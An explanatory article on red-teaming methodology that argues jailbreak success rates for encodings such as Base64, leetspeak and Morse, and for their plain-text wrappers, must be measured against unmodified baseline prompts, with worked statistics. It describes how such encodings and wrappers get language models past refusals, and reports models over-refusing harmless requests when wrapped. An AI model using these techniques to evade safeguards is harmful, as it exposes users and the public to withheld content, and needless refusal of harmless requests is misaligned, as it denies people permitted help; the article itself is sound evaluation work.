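# Unmodified baselines in red-teaming: measuring how much an attack transformation raises harmful-output rates

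## Red-team suites, transformed prompts and the unmodified condition

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out whether it will produce output that its developer wants it to withhold, such as help with a crime. Experts can do this by hand, one conversation at a time. An automated red-team suite sends the model a list of harmful requests, along with versions of each request rewritten in ways that may get past the model's refusals, and scores all the answers. Some rewrites are crude, such as putting the request into Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, or into leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits that look like them.

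The unmodified copies of the requests form the baseline. Models sometimes answer harmful requests even when they are undisguised, so measuring how many harmful answers a disguise caused requires a comparison with this baseline.

### One request through a suite

In a hypothetical suite of 200 harmful requests, one might start with the goal of getting the model to write a phishing email in a bank's name. Someone then puts that goal into plain words to create a seed prompt, which is a harmful request in its original wording. Microsoft supplies a curated set of seed prompts for each risk category with its AI Red Teaming Agent, while promptfoo, an open-source testing framework, generates them with modules that Promptfoo's *Architecture* calls plugins.

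Next come the transformations. A transformation is any change to a seed prompt that aims to get past refusal while keeping the goal. The testing platform Galtea, in Galtea's *What is a Red Teaming Strategy?*, separates the "what" of a test (the threat) from the "how" (the strategy), and transformations belong to the "how". Wrapping the request in a role-play is a transformation. So is an encoding, which rewrites the text by a fixed rule. A harmless phrase shows how four common encodings work:

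| Encoding | Rule | "Hello, world!" becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | Cut the text's bytes into groups of six bits and write each group as one of 64 characters | `SGVsbG8sIHdvcmxkIQ==` |
| ROT13 | Move each letter 13 places along the alphabet | `Uryyb, jbeyq!` |
| Leetspeak | Replace some letters with digits that resemble them | `H3110, w0r1d!` |
| Morse (letters only) | Write each letter as dots and dashes | `.... . .-.. .-.. --- / .-- --- .-. .-.. -..` |

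None of these encodings needs a secret key. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the exact text from Base64 or ROT13. Morse drops the capitals, and a leetspeak "1" may stand for an l or an i, so the reader has to guess a little. The attacker hopes that a keyword filter will miss the encoded text and that the model will still understand it.

An encoded request often comes with plain-text instructions, such as a request to decode it. These instructions, called the wrapper, may affect the answer as much as the encoding does. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of how safety training fails, therefore tested several versions of a Base64 attack. One encoded the request without asking for an encoded reply, one asked for an encoded reply to a plain request, and one sent the encoded text with no instructions.

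The suite now queries the target, which consists of the model, the sampling settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation) and any filters on input or output. These all count as part of the target because changing any of them can change the answers.

A model's answers also vary when nothing changes. The same model can refuse a phishing request once and answer it in full a minute later. This happens because a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely one.

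Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt changes between runs when no attack is applied. Larsen sent 876 prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and a judge model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed somewhere in the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of the prompts changed label between random seeds. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the judge. Labels were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly changed for requests about self-harm. All four models are small, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems. Still, if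 a model refuses the plain phishing request and answers its Base64 copy, chance alone may have produced the difference. Averaging over many seed prompts reduces the effect of chance.

Before a success rate can be calculated, a judge must label each response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as a search for refusal phrases) or another model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found trained classifiers in 39, general language models as judges in 35, refusal-phrase matching in 14 and human annotators in 13, often in combination. The measured success rate depends on the judge as well as the target model. When the researchers gave identical outputs to eight automated judges, one classifier counted 1.9% of 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, as successful attacks,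 and another counted 7.7%. A human annotator counted 5.0% of the same responses.

The last step is the average. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of transformed seed prompts whose response the judge labels harmful, and 66 of the 76 papers in the review report some version of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation that makes the parts visible. Write P for a seed prompt, τ for a transformation, L for the target and J for the judge, with J equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. For n seed prompts with one response each:

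ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

baseline rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ); Pᵢ)

The baseline is thus the special case in which τ leaves the prompt unchanged. In the formula, the judge assesses the response against the original P, whatever form the target received. A response to the Base64 copy therefore counts as a success if it fulfills the plain request. If 40 of the 200 Base64 copies in the invented suite lead to harmful responses, the ASR for Base64 is 20%.

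### Two targets with the same success rate

Suppose targets A and B both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% on the transformed prompts. On the 200 unmodified prompts, A gives 4 harmful responses, a baseline rate of 2%, and B gives 38, a baseline rate of 19%. The uplift, which is the ASR minus the baseline rate, is 18 percentage points for A and 1 point for B. The industry consortium MLCommons bases its jailbreak benchmark on the same kind of comparison.

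The developers of A and B need to fix different problems. A refuses almost everything in plain English but fails on Base64, so its developer should look at how it handles encoded text. B answers nearly a fifth of the requests in plain English, so a filter that decoded and blocked every Base64 message would leave it about as unsafe as before. Someone who saw only the two ASRs would tell both developers to fix the same problem.

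A baseline rate as high as B's is also a reason to reread the seed prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods whose 160 "harmful" prompts had baseline rates from 31% to 52% on Llama 2-generation models, and above 80% in some categories. Many of the prompts were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends first running the prompt set with no attack, and treats a high rate as evidence of noisy labels or an ill-fitting rubric. That goes a little too far, since the target may be permissive, and somebody has to read the prompts and responses to find out which explanation is correct.

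### Finding failures and measuring rates

Much red-teaming rightly does without a baseline. A tester who gets one usable phishing email out of a target has shown that the target can produce it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of ASR comparisons. Kaur (2026) gives the statistical reason in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: a reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that the target is capable of it, whereas a run of clean results provides almost no evidence about capability when the failure is rare.

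Microsoft's red team largely takes this approach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people have already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. Even so, its case studies include a rough baseline. One model that accepted both images and text usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when the team laid the instructions over an image. These rough frequencies were enough to locate the weakness, but would not be enough to state its size or tell whether the next month's version had improved.

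Measuring how much a transformation raises harmful-output rates requires a baseline rate for comparison. Kaur makes a similar point about comparisons between models. If an attack procedure succeeds in 90% of trials on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones, a single failed attempt shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. If it succeeds in 90% of trials on both, a failed attempt doesn't shift the odds at all. The same logic applies to encodings. One transcript can show that a Base64-encoded prompt produced a phishing email, but showing that Base64 weakens the target's refusals also requires testing the same prompts without the encoding.

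### How the tools include the baseline

The unmodified condition predates today's commercial tools. *Jailbroken* listed a baseline "attack" called "none", which presented each prompt as is, alongside its Base64 variants. Current tools differ mainly in how easily a user can leave out this condition.

Galtea's list of strategies starts with "Original", the unmodified prompt, which the user cannot deselect. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers who want an open-source framework to Promptfoo, which treats the plain prompts as a strategy named "basic". According to Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy*, it is on by default and can be switched off with one line of configuration. Promptfoo suggests doing so to cut the number of tests or to concentrate on modified inputs, which makes sense for a team that only wants to find failures. It also suggests switching "basic" off to evaluate how well the strategies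 are working. That is bad advice, because without the plain prompts Base64 would look equally effective against targets A and B. Promptfoo's own figures depend on the comparison. The table in its *Red Team Strategies* has a column for the increase in ASR, which lists "None" for "basic" and 20–30% for each of Base64, leetspeak, Morse and ROT13. These are a vendor's general figures and cannot replace a test on the target in question.

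Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent has a local and a cloud version. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, a local scan with no strategy selected sends only "baseline direct adversarial queries". Each strategy adds a converted copy of every query and keeps the original, so four seed prompts and four strategies give 20 prompt-response pairs, 4 plain and 16 transformed. The scorecard reports the plain result separately as `baseline_asr`, both overall and for each risk category. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* has the user list strategies by name, such as Flip and Base64, and does not mention a baseline. The local version does not work with Microsoft's new Foundry portal, so teams that have moved there should check that their output includes plain prompts before they calculate any uplift.

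The Agent is built on PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* lists three uses for PyRIT's baseline: measuring the target's default defenses, providing a point of comparison, and calculating "attack lift", or how much each strategy improves on the plain prompt. Most of PyRIT's ready-made test campaigns run the baseline unless the user opts out, but Microsoft's *Scenarios* lists exceptions. The jailbreak campaign omits it by default, on the grounds that its many templates already cover the same surface, so users have to switch it on to measure uplift. Campaigns that consist only of multi-turn conversations can rule it out altogether, because comparing them with a single plain message would be unfair.

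Turning on the baseline does not guarantee a usable comparison. Microsoft's sample PyRIT report shows two baseline results and two Base64 results, all failed attacks, and lists four unique objectives, PyRIT's term for the requests under test. With four results for four objectives, no request was tested both plain and encoded, so the two plain results are not a baseline for the two encoded ones.

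## What the unmodified condition must hold fixed

Suppose the invented suite of 200 seed prompts produces 10 harmful responses when the prompts go out in plain English and 24 when they go out in Base64. The rate has risen from 5% to 12%, and the natural conclusion is that Base64 raised it by 7 percentage points. That follows only if all of these premises are true:

1. Each Base64 copy asks for the same thing as its plain version.
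2. The target had the same settings, system prompt and filters in both conditions.
3. Each seed prompt got the same number of attempts in both conditions.
4. The judge was equally accurate on both sets of responses.
5. Nothing else differed between the two conditions.

If one of these premises is false, something other than Base64 may account for some of the 7 points, or Base64's effect may be larger than 7 points. Base64 preserves the text exactly, so it can't make the premise about goals false, but a rewording by another model can. The premise that nothing else differed is usually false for encoded prompts, because they come with a wrapper.

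### The clinical-trial comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care. Three years later, 65% of the treated patients and 40% of the others are alive. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the treatment is better extends to everyone who might take the drug. It also assumes that three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better" when side effects and cost also matter.

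Suppose medical researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. Some patients die in the third year whichever treatment they receive, so the comparison would favor the new treatment even if it did nothing, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake, which no reasonable medical researcher would make, is common in red-teaming papers, for example when one attack gets hundreds of attempts per request and another gets one.

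They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Both rest on a distinction between the judge J and the true standard of success, s, which might be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the developer's policy. A suite can only use J and a finite list of prompts. What its success rate estimates is a probability:

α(τ) = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ]

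Here P is a random draw from all the requests the team cares about, and the baseline rate estimates the same probability with the prompt unmodified.

Conceptual coherence means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. For an uplift, they should differ only in the transformation τ, so the target, the range of requests, the number of attempts and the standard s must all match. Measurement validity means that the suite's rates accurately estimate those probabilities. This requires seed prompts that the target ought to refuse and a judge that applies s about equally well to plain and encoded conversations.

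Careful measurement doesn't make up for a bad definition of "unsafe". Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition under which a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition without error, and the resulting rates would still not measure safety.

Red-teamers can send the same seed prompt both plain and encoded, whereas clinical trials need random assignment because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. If every seed prompt is sent both ways, neither condition can end up with the easier requests.

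### Keeping the target the same

A team that sends the plain prompts in March and the Base64 copies in May may be testing two different targets. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. In February the name "GPT-3.5" began to point to a newer version, and the success rates of all but one of the attacks fell. "GPT-4" pointed to the same dated version throughout, but the success rate of Base64 still fell slightly. These models are now old, but running both conditions at the same time still makes sense for any model that a provider hosts and can change without notice.

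Running the model on one's own hardware prevents silent updates but leaves a smaller problem, which is that identical prompts can still produce different responses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, reran identical prompts on open models at the equivalent of temperature zero. Between 12% and 58% of the responses were the same word for word, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. They attribute this to batching. The hardware processes prompts in groups, and the makeup of each group changes the order in which numbers are rounded. The changes nearly canceled out in the averages. Still, mixing plain and transformed prompts in the same run takes no extra work and keeps silent updates and batching effects from falling on only one condition.

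Limits on response length are easy to overlook because they are nominally the same in both conditions. Base64 text is about a third longer than the text it encodes. If the target answers in Base64, a limit that leaves room for a whole phishing email in plain English may cut off the encoded one, and the judge may then count a successful attack as a failure. Zhang and colleagues chose their limit after looking at the longest responses in a pilot run, to keep the judge from mistaking a truncated answer for no answer. Filters should also be either on in both conditions or off in both.

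### Separating the encoding from its wrapper

Because the plain prompt has no wrapper, a comparison with an encoded prompt usually changes two things at once. Medical researchers handle the same difficulty with a placebo, a pill that is like the real one except that it lacks the drug. The equivalent here is to put the wrapper around the plain request, with nothing encoded. In the invented suite, the results might look like this:

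| Condition | Harmful responses out of 200 | Rate | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 10 | 5% | |
| Plain request with wrapper | 22 | 11% | +6 points |
| Encoded request with wrapper | 24 | 12% | +1 point |

Six of the seven points come from the wrapper. The remaining point is two seed prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance. A developer who saw only the top and bottom rows would probably install a filter that decodes Base64 before the request reaches the model. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the rate would fall only from 12% to 11%, because the model would still receive the wrapper.

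The 7-point uplift is still correct for the attack as a whole, including the wrapper, and both rates can be valid measurements of comparable things. But it is a mistake to call the uplift "the effect of Base64".

A harmless version of this control appears in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of language models in medicine that tested a wrapper intended to make models hold back when the evidence is too thin for an answer. The rate of unsafe overconfidence was 46.7% with the standard prompt, 22.9% with the wrapper, and 37.7% with a neutral version that kept the wrapper's structure but dropped the advice to hold back. Of the total improvement of 23.8 percentage points, 9.0 came from the structure and 14.8 from the advice. Putting an instruction to commit to an answer into the same structure raised the rate to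 79.8%, which suggests that small changes to a wrapper's instructions can have a large effect.

Zhang and colleagues ran the three-step control on a real encoding. Their encoding replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, and their wrapper announces that the request is encoded. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and its 100 harmless requests on matching themes, and tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted refusals and did not calculate an ASR, because their harmfulness judge had proved unreliable. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused:

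| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: wrapper only | Harmful: encoded, with wrapper | Harmless: plain | Harmless: wrapper only | Harmless: encoded, with wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 99 | 98 | 10 | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 92 | 88 | 11 | 12 | 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 | 98 | 93 | 16 | 46 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 60 | 91 | 1 | 12 | 64 |

The wrapper's effect is clearest on the harmless requests, because three of the four models already refused almost every harmful request in plain text, so their refusal rates could barely rise. Llama refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain text and 83% in the wrapper with no letters changed. For Qwen, the wrapper made no difference, and refusals rose only when the letters were changed. A team therefore can't measure the wrapper's effect on one model and subtract it from the results for another.

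On Mistral, refusals of harmful requests rose by 54 points, with the wrapper accounting for 23 and the encoding for 31. That split is uncertain because the judge counted responses that merely repeated the request as refusals. A detector flagged 38% of Mistral's wrapper-only responses as possible repetitions, but it could not distinguish repetitions from answers that quoted the request in passing.

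In the invented suite the wrapper helped the attacker, but on Llama and Mistral it made the models more likely to refuse. Such a wrapper can hide the effect of an encoding that gets past refusal. If the wrapper lowers the harmful-output rate by 4 points and the encoding then raises it by 4, a two-way comparison shows no uplift, and the team may conclude that the target handles the encoding safely. An attacker who finds a wrapper that triggers fewer refusals will get a different result. Zhang and colleagues ran the three-step control on small models with only one encoding, so their results show that the wrapper can matter this much, but not how often it does with other encodings or on larger models.

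One weakness of the three-step control is that the split between wrapper and encoding depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the team also sends the encoded requests with no wrapper, as *Jailbroken* did in 2023, and gets a rate of 1% because the target mostly can't handle them without instructions. Going from plain to encoded now lowers the rate by 4 points, and adding the wrapper raises it by 11. The total is still 7, but the encoding's share changes from +1 to −4. Both splits are valid, but the encoding and the wrapper work partly in combination, and only the full set of four rates shows this. If the team can run only three conditions, the wrapper on plain text is usually a better choice than the encoding alone, since few attackers would leave out instructions that the target needs.

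The other weakness is that a wrapper can describe plain text incorrectly. A target that is asked to decode something but receives ordinary English may react to the mismatch, which could explain some of Llama's 83%. A neutral wrapper of the kind used in the medical study would help to check this. It could, for instance, introduce the request in about as many words without mentioning a code.

### When a rewording changes the goal

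Some transformations don't follow a fixed rule. For example, a suite may use a second language model to rewrite each seed prompt in a more innocent tone, and the rewrite may make the goal less harmful as well as the wording. A request for a phishing email in a bank's name can become a request for an explanation of how bank phishing works. The target model appropriately answers the new request, and the suite may record a successful attack.

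How much this distorts the measured success rate depends on what the judge is shown. Suppose 40 of 200 rewordings have lost the original goal, and the target answers 30 of them harmlessly. The other 160 keep the goal, and 16 of them get harmful responses. A judge that is shown only the reworded prompts and checks whether the target complied will count 46 successes, a rate of 23%. A judge that compares the responses with the original seed prompts will count 16, or 8%. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, requires the comparison with the original because a transformation may change the prompt too much for the judge to recognize the intent. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts a response as a success only if it is relevant to the harmful intent, is factually correct, gives steps in a workable order and has enough detail to be useful.

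Judging against the original request prevents the false successes, but the 8% is still not a fair figure. For 40 of the seed prompts, the rewording altered the harmful request, so the attack could not have succeeded. The rate among the 160 faithful rewordings is 10%. The team can drop the 40 altered prompts if it also drops their plain versions and recalculates the baseline on the remaining 160. The result then applies only to those 160. If the rewriter tends to soften the most extreme requests, the dropped prompts will include many that the target refuses most firmly.

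Finding the altered prompts requires comparing each rewording with its seed before looking at any response. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops attacks and guardrails against each other, uses a model with a strict rubric to compare the action requested, the intended outcome and any essential targets or constraints. A rewording fails if it shares only the seed's topic or keywords, asks about preventing the harm or discussing it in general, keeps only part of the goal, or leaves the goal ambiguous. This strictness suits an uplift measurement, because losing a few usable prompts is a smaller problem than counting harmless answers as successes.

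### Seed prompts that violate no policy

A comparison that holds everything fixed can still mislead if its seed prompts are harmless, because answering a harmless request is not a safety failure in either condition.

*JailbreakRadar* is the 17-method evaluation, with baseline rates of 31% to 52%, that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized for its harmless prompts. Chu and colleagues merged the usage policies of five large providers into 16 categories and collected 10 questions for each, some from earlier datasets and some from a language model. Two annotators checked that every question violated the policy for its category. Across the nine models they tested, none newer than 2024, average baseline rates by category ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for failures to disclose the use of AI.

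In Chu and colleagues' study, the average baseline for questions on political activities was 86%, which mostly reflects how the questions were worded. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 10 questions in this category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the study. They found that a helpful answer would clearly violate the policy for one question, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. Many of the questions asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate campaign material for various groups, without naming a campaign or a group. Llama 3 answered one of these by saying that it could help and asking for details, which is hard to see as a safety failure. Chu and colleagues suggest that categories with high baselines seem "less harmful", so the people who trained the models paid less attention to them or accepted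 some violations to keep the models useful. That may be part of the explanation.

The two annotators evidently missed the problem, perhaps because a question can belong to a forbidden topic without asking for anything forbidden. A better check is to imagine a fully helpful answer and decide whether it would break the policy. The team should also record which version of the policy it used, since providers revise their policies.

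Weak seed prompts do more than raise the baseline. They can also make an attack look feeble. Chu and colleagues' own results show this when the average rate over all the attacks is set beside the baseline:

| Category | Baseline rate | Average rate over the attacks | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% | +39 points |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% | +32 points |
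| Adult content | 83% | 64% | −19 points |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% | −16 points |

In the ten categories with baselines below 35%, the attacks raised the rate by about 31 points on average. In the other six, they lowered it by about 18. Pooling all 16 gives a rise of about 13 points, which describes neither group. These figures are rough, because many of the attacks got up to 50 tries while the baseline got one, and some attacks ran only on the open models. But extra tries can't explain why the attacks did worse than plain questions in six categories. For Llama 3.1, Chu and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards react to the jailbreak text itself. For example, a model that answers a plain question about dating apps may refuse the same question when it is wrapped in a jailbreak. A developer can use the drop to study over-caution, but not to measure how much harmful output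 the jailbreak can elicit.

### Keeping only the prompts that the target refused

A team can avoid high baselines by sending every seed prompt once and discarding those that the target answers. This is reasonable because an attack can't improve on a prompt that already succeeds in plain English, and the definition in *SoK* starts from a harmful prompt that the model "would normally" refuse. But one refusal doesn't prove that the target always refuses the prompt, so the team can't assume that the baseline for the remaining prompts is zero.

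Suppose the target never gives a harmful response to 100 of the 200 seed prompts and gives one 20% of the time to each of the other 100. The true baseline rate is 10%. The team sends all 200 once, gets about 20 harmful responses and discards those prompts. That leaves 180, of which 100 never succeed and 80 still succeed 20% of the time. If the team now sends these 180 again, completely unchanged, it can expect 16 harmful responses:

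(80 / 180) × 0.2 = (0.4 / 0.9) × 0.2 ≈ 8.9%

A transformation that leaves every prompt unchanged appears to have raised the rate from 0% to 8.9%. Any real encoding that had no effect would appear to raise the rate by the same 8.9 points when tested on the same 180 prompts.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When chance helps produce an extreme result, the next result tends to be less extreme. Students with the worst scores on one exam tend to do a little better on the next, even without extra lessons, because some of them had a bad day. Here, 80 of the 180 surviving prompts were ones the target had refused but doesn't always refuse.

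The size of the effect depends on how much the prompts vary. Write μ for the average success probability over all the seed prompts and σ² for its variance from prompt to prompt. The expected rate when the surviving prompts go out again is

μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

In the example, μ is 0.1 and σ² is 0.01, which gives 0.089. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of succeeding, the variance would be zero and the second run's rate would still be 10%, so the filter would have no effect. The filter would work as intended, and the formula would give zero, if each prompt either always or never succeeded. Real prompts fall between these two cases.

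Larsen ran unmodified harmful prompts repeatedly and found that many got mixed results. One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers in 20 runs, so a filter based on a single run would have kept it half the time. Filtering on one response is riskier at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

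Requiring more refusals before keeping a prompt reduces the false rise only slowly. In the invented suite, a filter that required three refusals in a row would still leave a false rise of 6.8 points, and one that required ten would leave 1.9. Selecting the prompts on one run and measuring their baseline on a fresh one takes far fewer queries. The team sends the 180 selected prompts again in plain form and uses the second result, about 8.9%, as the baseline. An encoding with no effect will then also score about 8.9%, so its expected uplift will be zero. This result applies to the 180 selected prompts, which are slightly harder than the original 200, and the team should say so in the write-up.

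This remedy needs some randomness in the target's answers. At temperature zero, a second run mostly repeats the first, so a prompt that the target barely refused will look like a firm refusal both times, even though almost any small change to the text might get it answered. Running both conditions at the temperature that real users get reduces this problem. Alternatively, researchers can skip the filter and choose seed prompts by reading them against the policy. Because this choice ignores the responses, it can't favor prompts that the target refused by chance.

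A team that tries several wordings of a wrapper on its seed prompts and reports the best score will overstate how well that wrapper works, because the best score is probably partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the equivalent error in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own programs and keep the versions that score well. When the system reused the same 16 test items throughout, the final program's score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items it was still 1 to 5 points too high. Running the chosen wrapper again on the same prompts only partly corrects the error, since the wording may happen to suit those prompts. The team should choose the wrapper on one set of seed prompts and measure the uplift on another.

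## Ways to express the uplift

In the invented suite, 5% of the plain requests and 12% of the Base64 requests got harmful responses, where "Base64" means the encoding together with its wrapper. If the comparison is sound, the team can correctly express the rise as 7 percentage points, 140% or a factor of 2.4, and its apparent size depends on which they choose.

Every seed prompt went out in both forms, so each one belongs in one cell of this table:

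| | Harmful in Base64 | Not harmful in Base64 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful in plain English | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Not harmful in plain English | 18 | 172 | 190 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The discordant pairs are the 18 seed prompts that got a harmful response only in Base64 and the 4 that got one only in plain English.

### Four measures from the same counts

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
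| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference (the uplift) | 24/200 − 10/200 | 7 points | How many more requests in every 100 get a harmful response when encoded? |
| Ratio | (24/200) ÷ (10/200) | 2.4 | How many times as often do encoded requests get a harmful response? |
| Odds ratio | (24/176) ÷ (10/190) | about 2.6 | By what factor does encoding multiply the odds of a harmful response? |
| Conditional success | 18/190 | 9.5% | Of the requests that got no harmful response in plain English, what share get one when encoded? |

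The difference can be expressed as a number of responses. Encoding all 200 requests produces 14 more harmful responses, or about one extra for every 14 requests.

The ratio of the two rates doesn't show how many more harmful responses the attack produces. Rises from 5% to 12% and from 0.05% to 0.12% both have a ratio of 2.4, but over a million requests the first means 70,000 more harmful responses and the second means 700. The ratio does show how much the target's refusals have weakened relative to the baseline. People often confuse the ratio with the difference because both can be written with a percent sign. A rise from 5% to 12% is 7 percentage points, but "the rate rose by 7%" literally means that it went from 5% to 5.35%.

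Odds compare the harmful responses with the harmless ones instead of with the total. The odds are 24 to 176 for the encoded requests and 10 to 190 for the plain ones. When harmful responses are rare, odds and rates are almost the same, so the odds ratio of 2.6 is close to the ratio of rates, 2.4. The two ratios diverge as harmful responses become common. A rise from 50% to 80% has a ratio of rates of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4, and a reader who takes the 4 to mean "four times as often" will greatly overestimate the increase. Odds have the advantage of no upper limit, which helps in comparing targets whose baselines are far apart.

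The same table also gives a second odds ratio. The first, 2.6, comes from comparing the plain and encoded requests as two separate groups, without matching responses to the same seed prompt. If we assume that encoding multiplies every seed prompt's own odds by the same factor, we can estimate that factor from the discordant pairs alone, as 18/4 = 4.5. This paired ratio is usually further from 1, because the unpaired ratio averages over easy and hard seed prompts, which dilutes the effect. The paired ratio is also unstable when either count is small. Here, one more loss would lower it to 3.6, and one fewer would raise it to 6. A team that reports an odds ratio should say which kind it calculated.

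Conditional success is probably closest to what people mean when they say an encoding "breaks" a model, since it starts from requests the model handled safely. But it ignores the 4 seed prompts that Base64 made less successful, and filtering on a single refusal biases it upward.

### Gains and losses

The 6 seed prompts that got harmful responses both ways count equally towards both rates, so they cancel out of the difference:

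uplift = (gained − lost) / n = (18 − 4) / 200 = 7%

A 7-point uplift therefore fixes the net change but not the number of seed prompts that the encoding affected. Suppose the team also tests leetspeak and Morse on the same 200 seed prompts and gets these counts:

| Encoding | Harmful both ways | Gained | Lost | Neither | ASR | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 172 | 12% | +7 points |
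| Leetspeak | 10 | 14 | 0 | 176 | 12% | +7 points |
| Morse | 0 | 24 | 10 | 166 | 12% | +7 points |

The difference, the ratio and the first kind of odds ratio are identical for all three, but leetspeak changed the outcome for 14 seed prompts and Morse for 34. Leetspeak kept every success from plain English and added 14, whereas Morse lost all 10 of those successes and gained 24 others. The developer should read the 10 conversations in which Morse made the request fail, since the target may have failed to understand the Morse, or may have recognized it and become more careful.

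The losses matter less to an attacker, who can send each request both plain and transformed and keep the better answer. That attacker gets harmful responses to 24 of the seed prompts with leetspeak, 28 with Base64 and 34 with Morse, although part of the advantage over plain requests comes from trying twice.

Random changes of label also produce gains and losses, in about equal numbers. They tend to cancel out of the difference, but they inflate the number of discordant pairs. A team that wants to know how many seed prompts an encoding really affects can send the plain prompts twice and count the discordant pairs between those two runs for comparison.

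Gains and losses also explain why the same encoding can have a positive uplift on one target and a negative one on another. Write b for the baseline rate, g for the share of plain failures that become successes and l for the share of plain successes that become failures. Then:

uplift = (1 − b) × g − b × l

For Base64 in the invented suite, g is 18/190, or 9.5%, and l is 4/10, or 40%. With b at 5%, the formula gives an uplift of 7 points, from 9 points of gains minus 2 points of losses. If g and l stay the same while the baseline rises, the uplift falls to zero at a baseline of about 19% and to −15 points at 50%. The encoding still succeeds on about one in ten of the requests that fail in plain English, but there are fewer of those requests and more plain-English successes to lose.

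In practice, g and l would probably change with the baseline, but the formula may partly explain why the attacks in *JailbreakRadar* raised the harmful-output rate in categories with low baselines and lowered it in categories with high ones. An attack with negative uplift in a high-baseline category may still work on requests that the target refuses, and g would measure this.

### Floors, ceilings and rankings

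A harmful-output rate must be between 0% and 100%, so the baseline limits how much a transformation can raise or lower it. From a baseline of 5%, a transformation can add up to 95 percentage points but remove only 5. From a baseline of 80%, it can add at most 20 points, so the ratio of the transformed rate to the baseline can't exceed 1.25.

Figures from Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, show how the floor of zero limits how far a success rate can fall. Cisco tested 15 models with single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, and multi-turn attacks, which unfold over a conversation. Neither condition is an unmodified baseline, so the change between them isn't an uplift in the sense used here, but the arithmetic is the same. The success rate against Amazon's Nova Lite was 34.74 percentage points lower with multi-turn attacks. The rate against GPT-5.4 could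 not have fallen that far, because it was only 2.74% with single-turn attacks.

A baseline near zero also makes the ratio unstable. If Base64 has an ASR of 12% and two of the 200 plain requests get harmful responses, the ratio is 12. If one does, the ratio is 24, and if none does, the ratio is undefined. Analysts sometimes add half a success to each count to avoid dividing by zero. In the last case that would give a ratio of 49, which mostly reflects the choice of a half. The difference changes much less, from 11 to 12 percentage points across the three cases. It is therefore the safer number to report for targets that refuse nearly all plain requests.

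The measures can also disagree about which problem is worse. Suppose the suite contains 100 seed prompts about fraud and 100 about weapons, with these results:

| Hazard | Plain | Encoded | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Weapons | 1% | 6% | +5 points | 6.0 | 6.3 |

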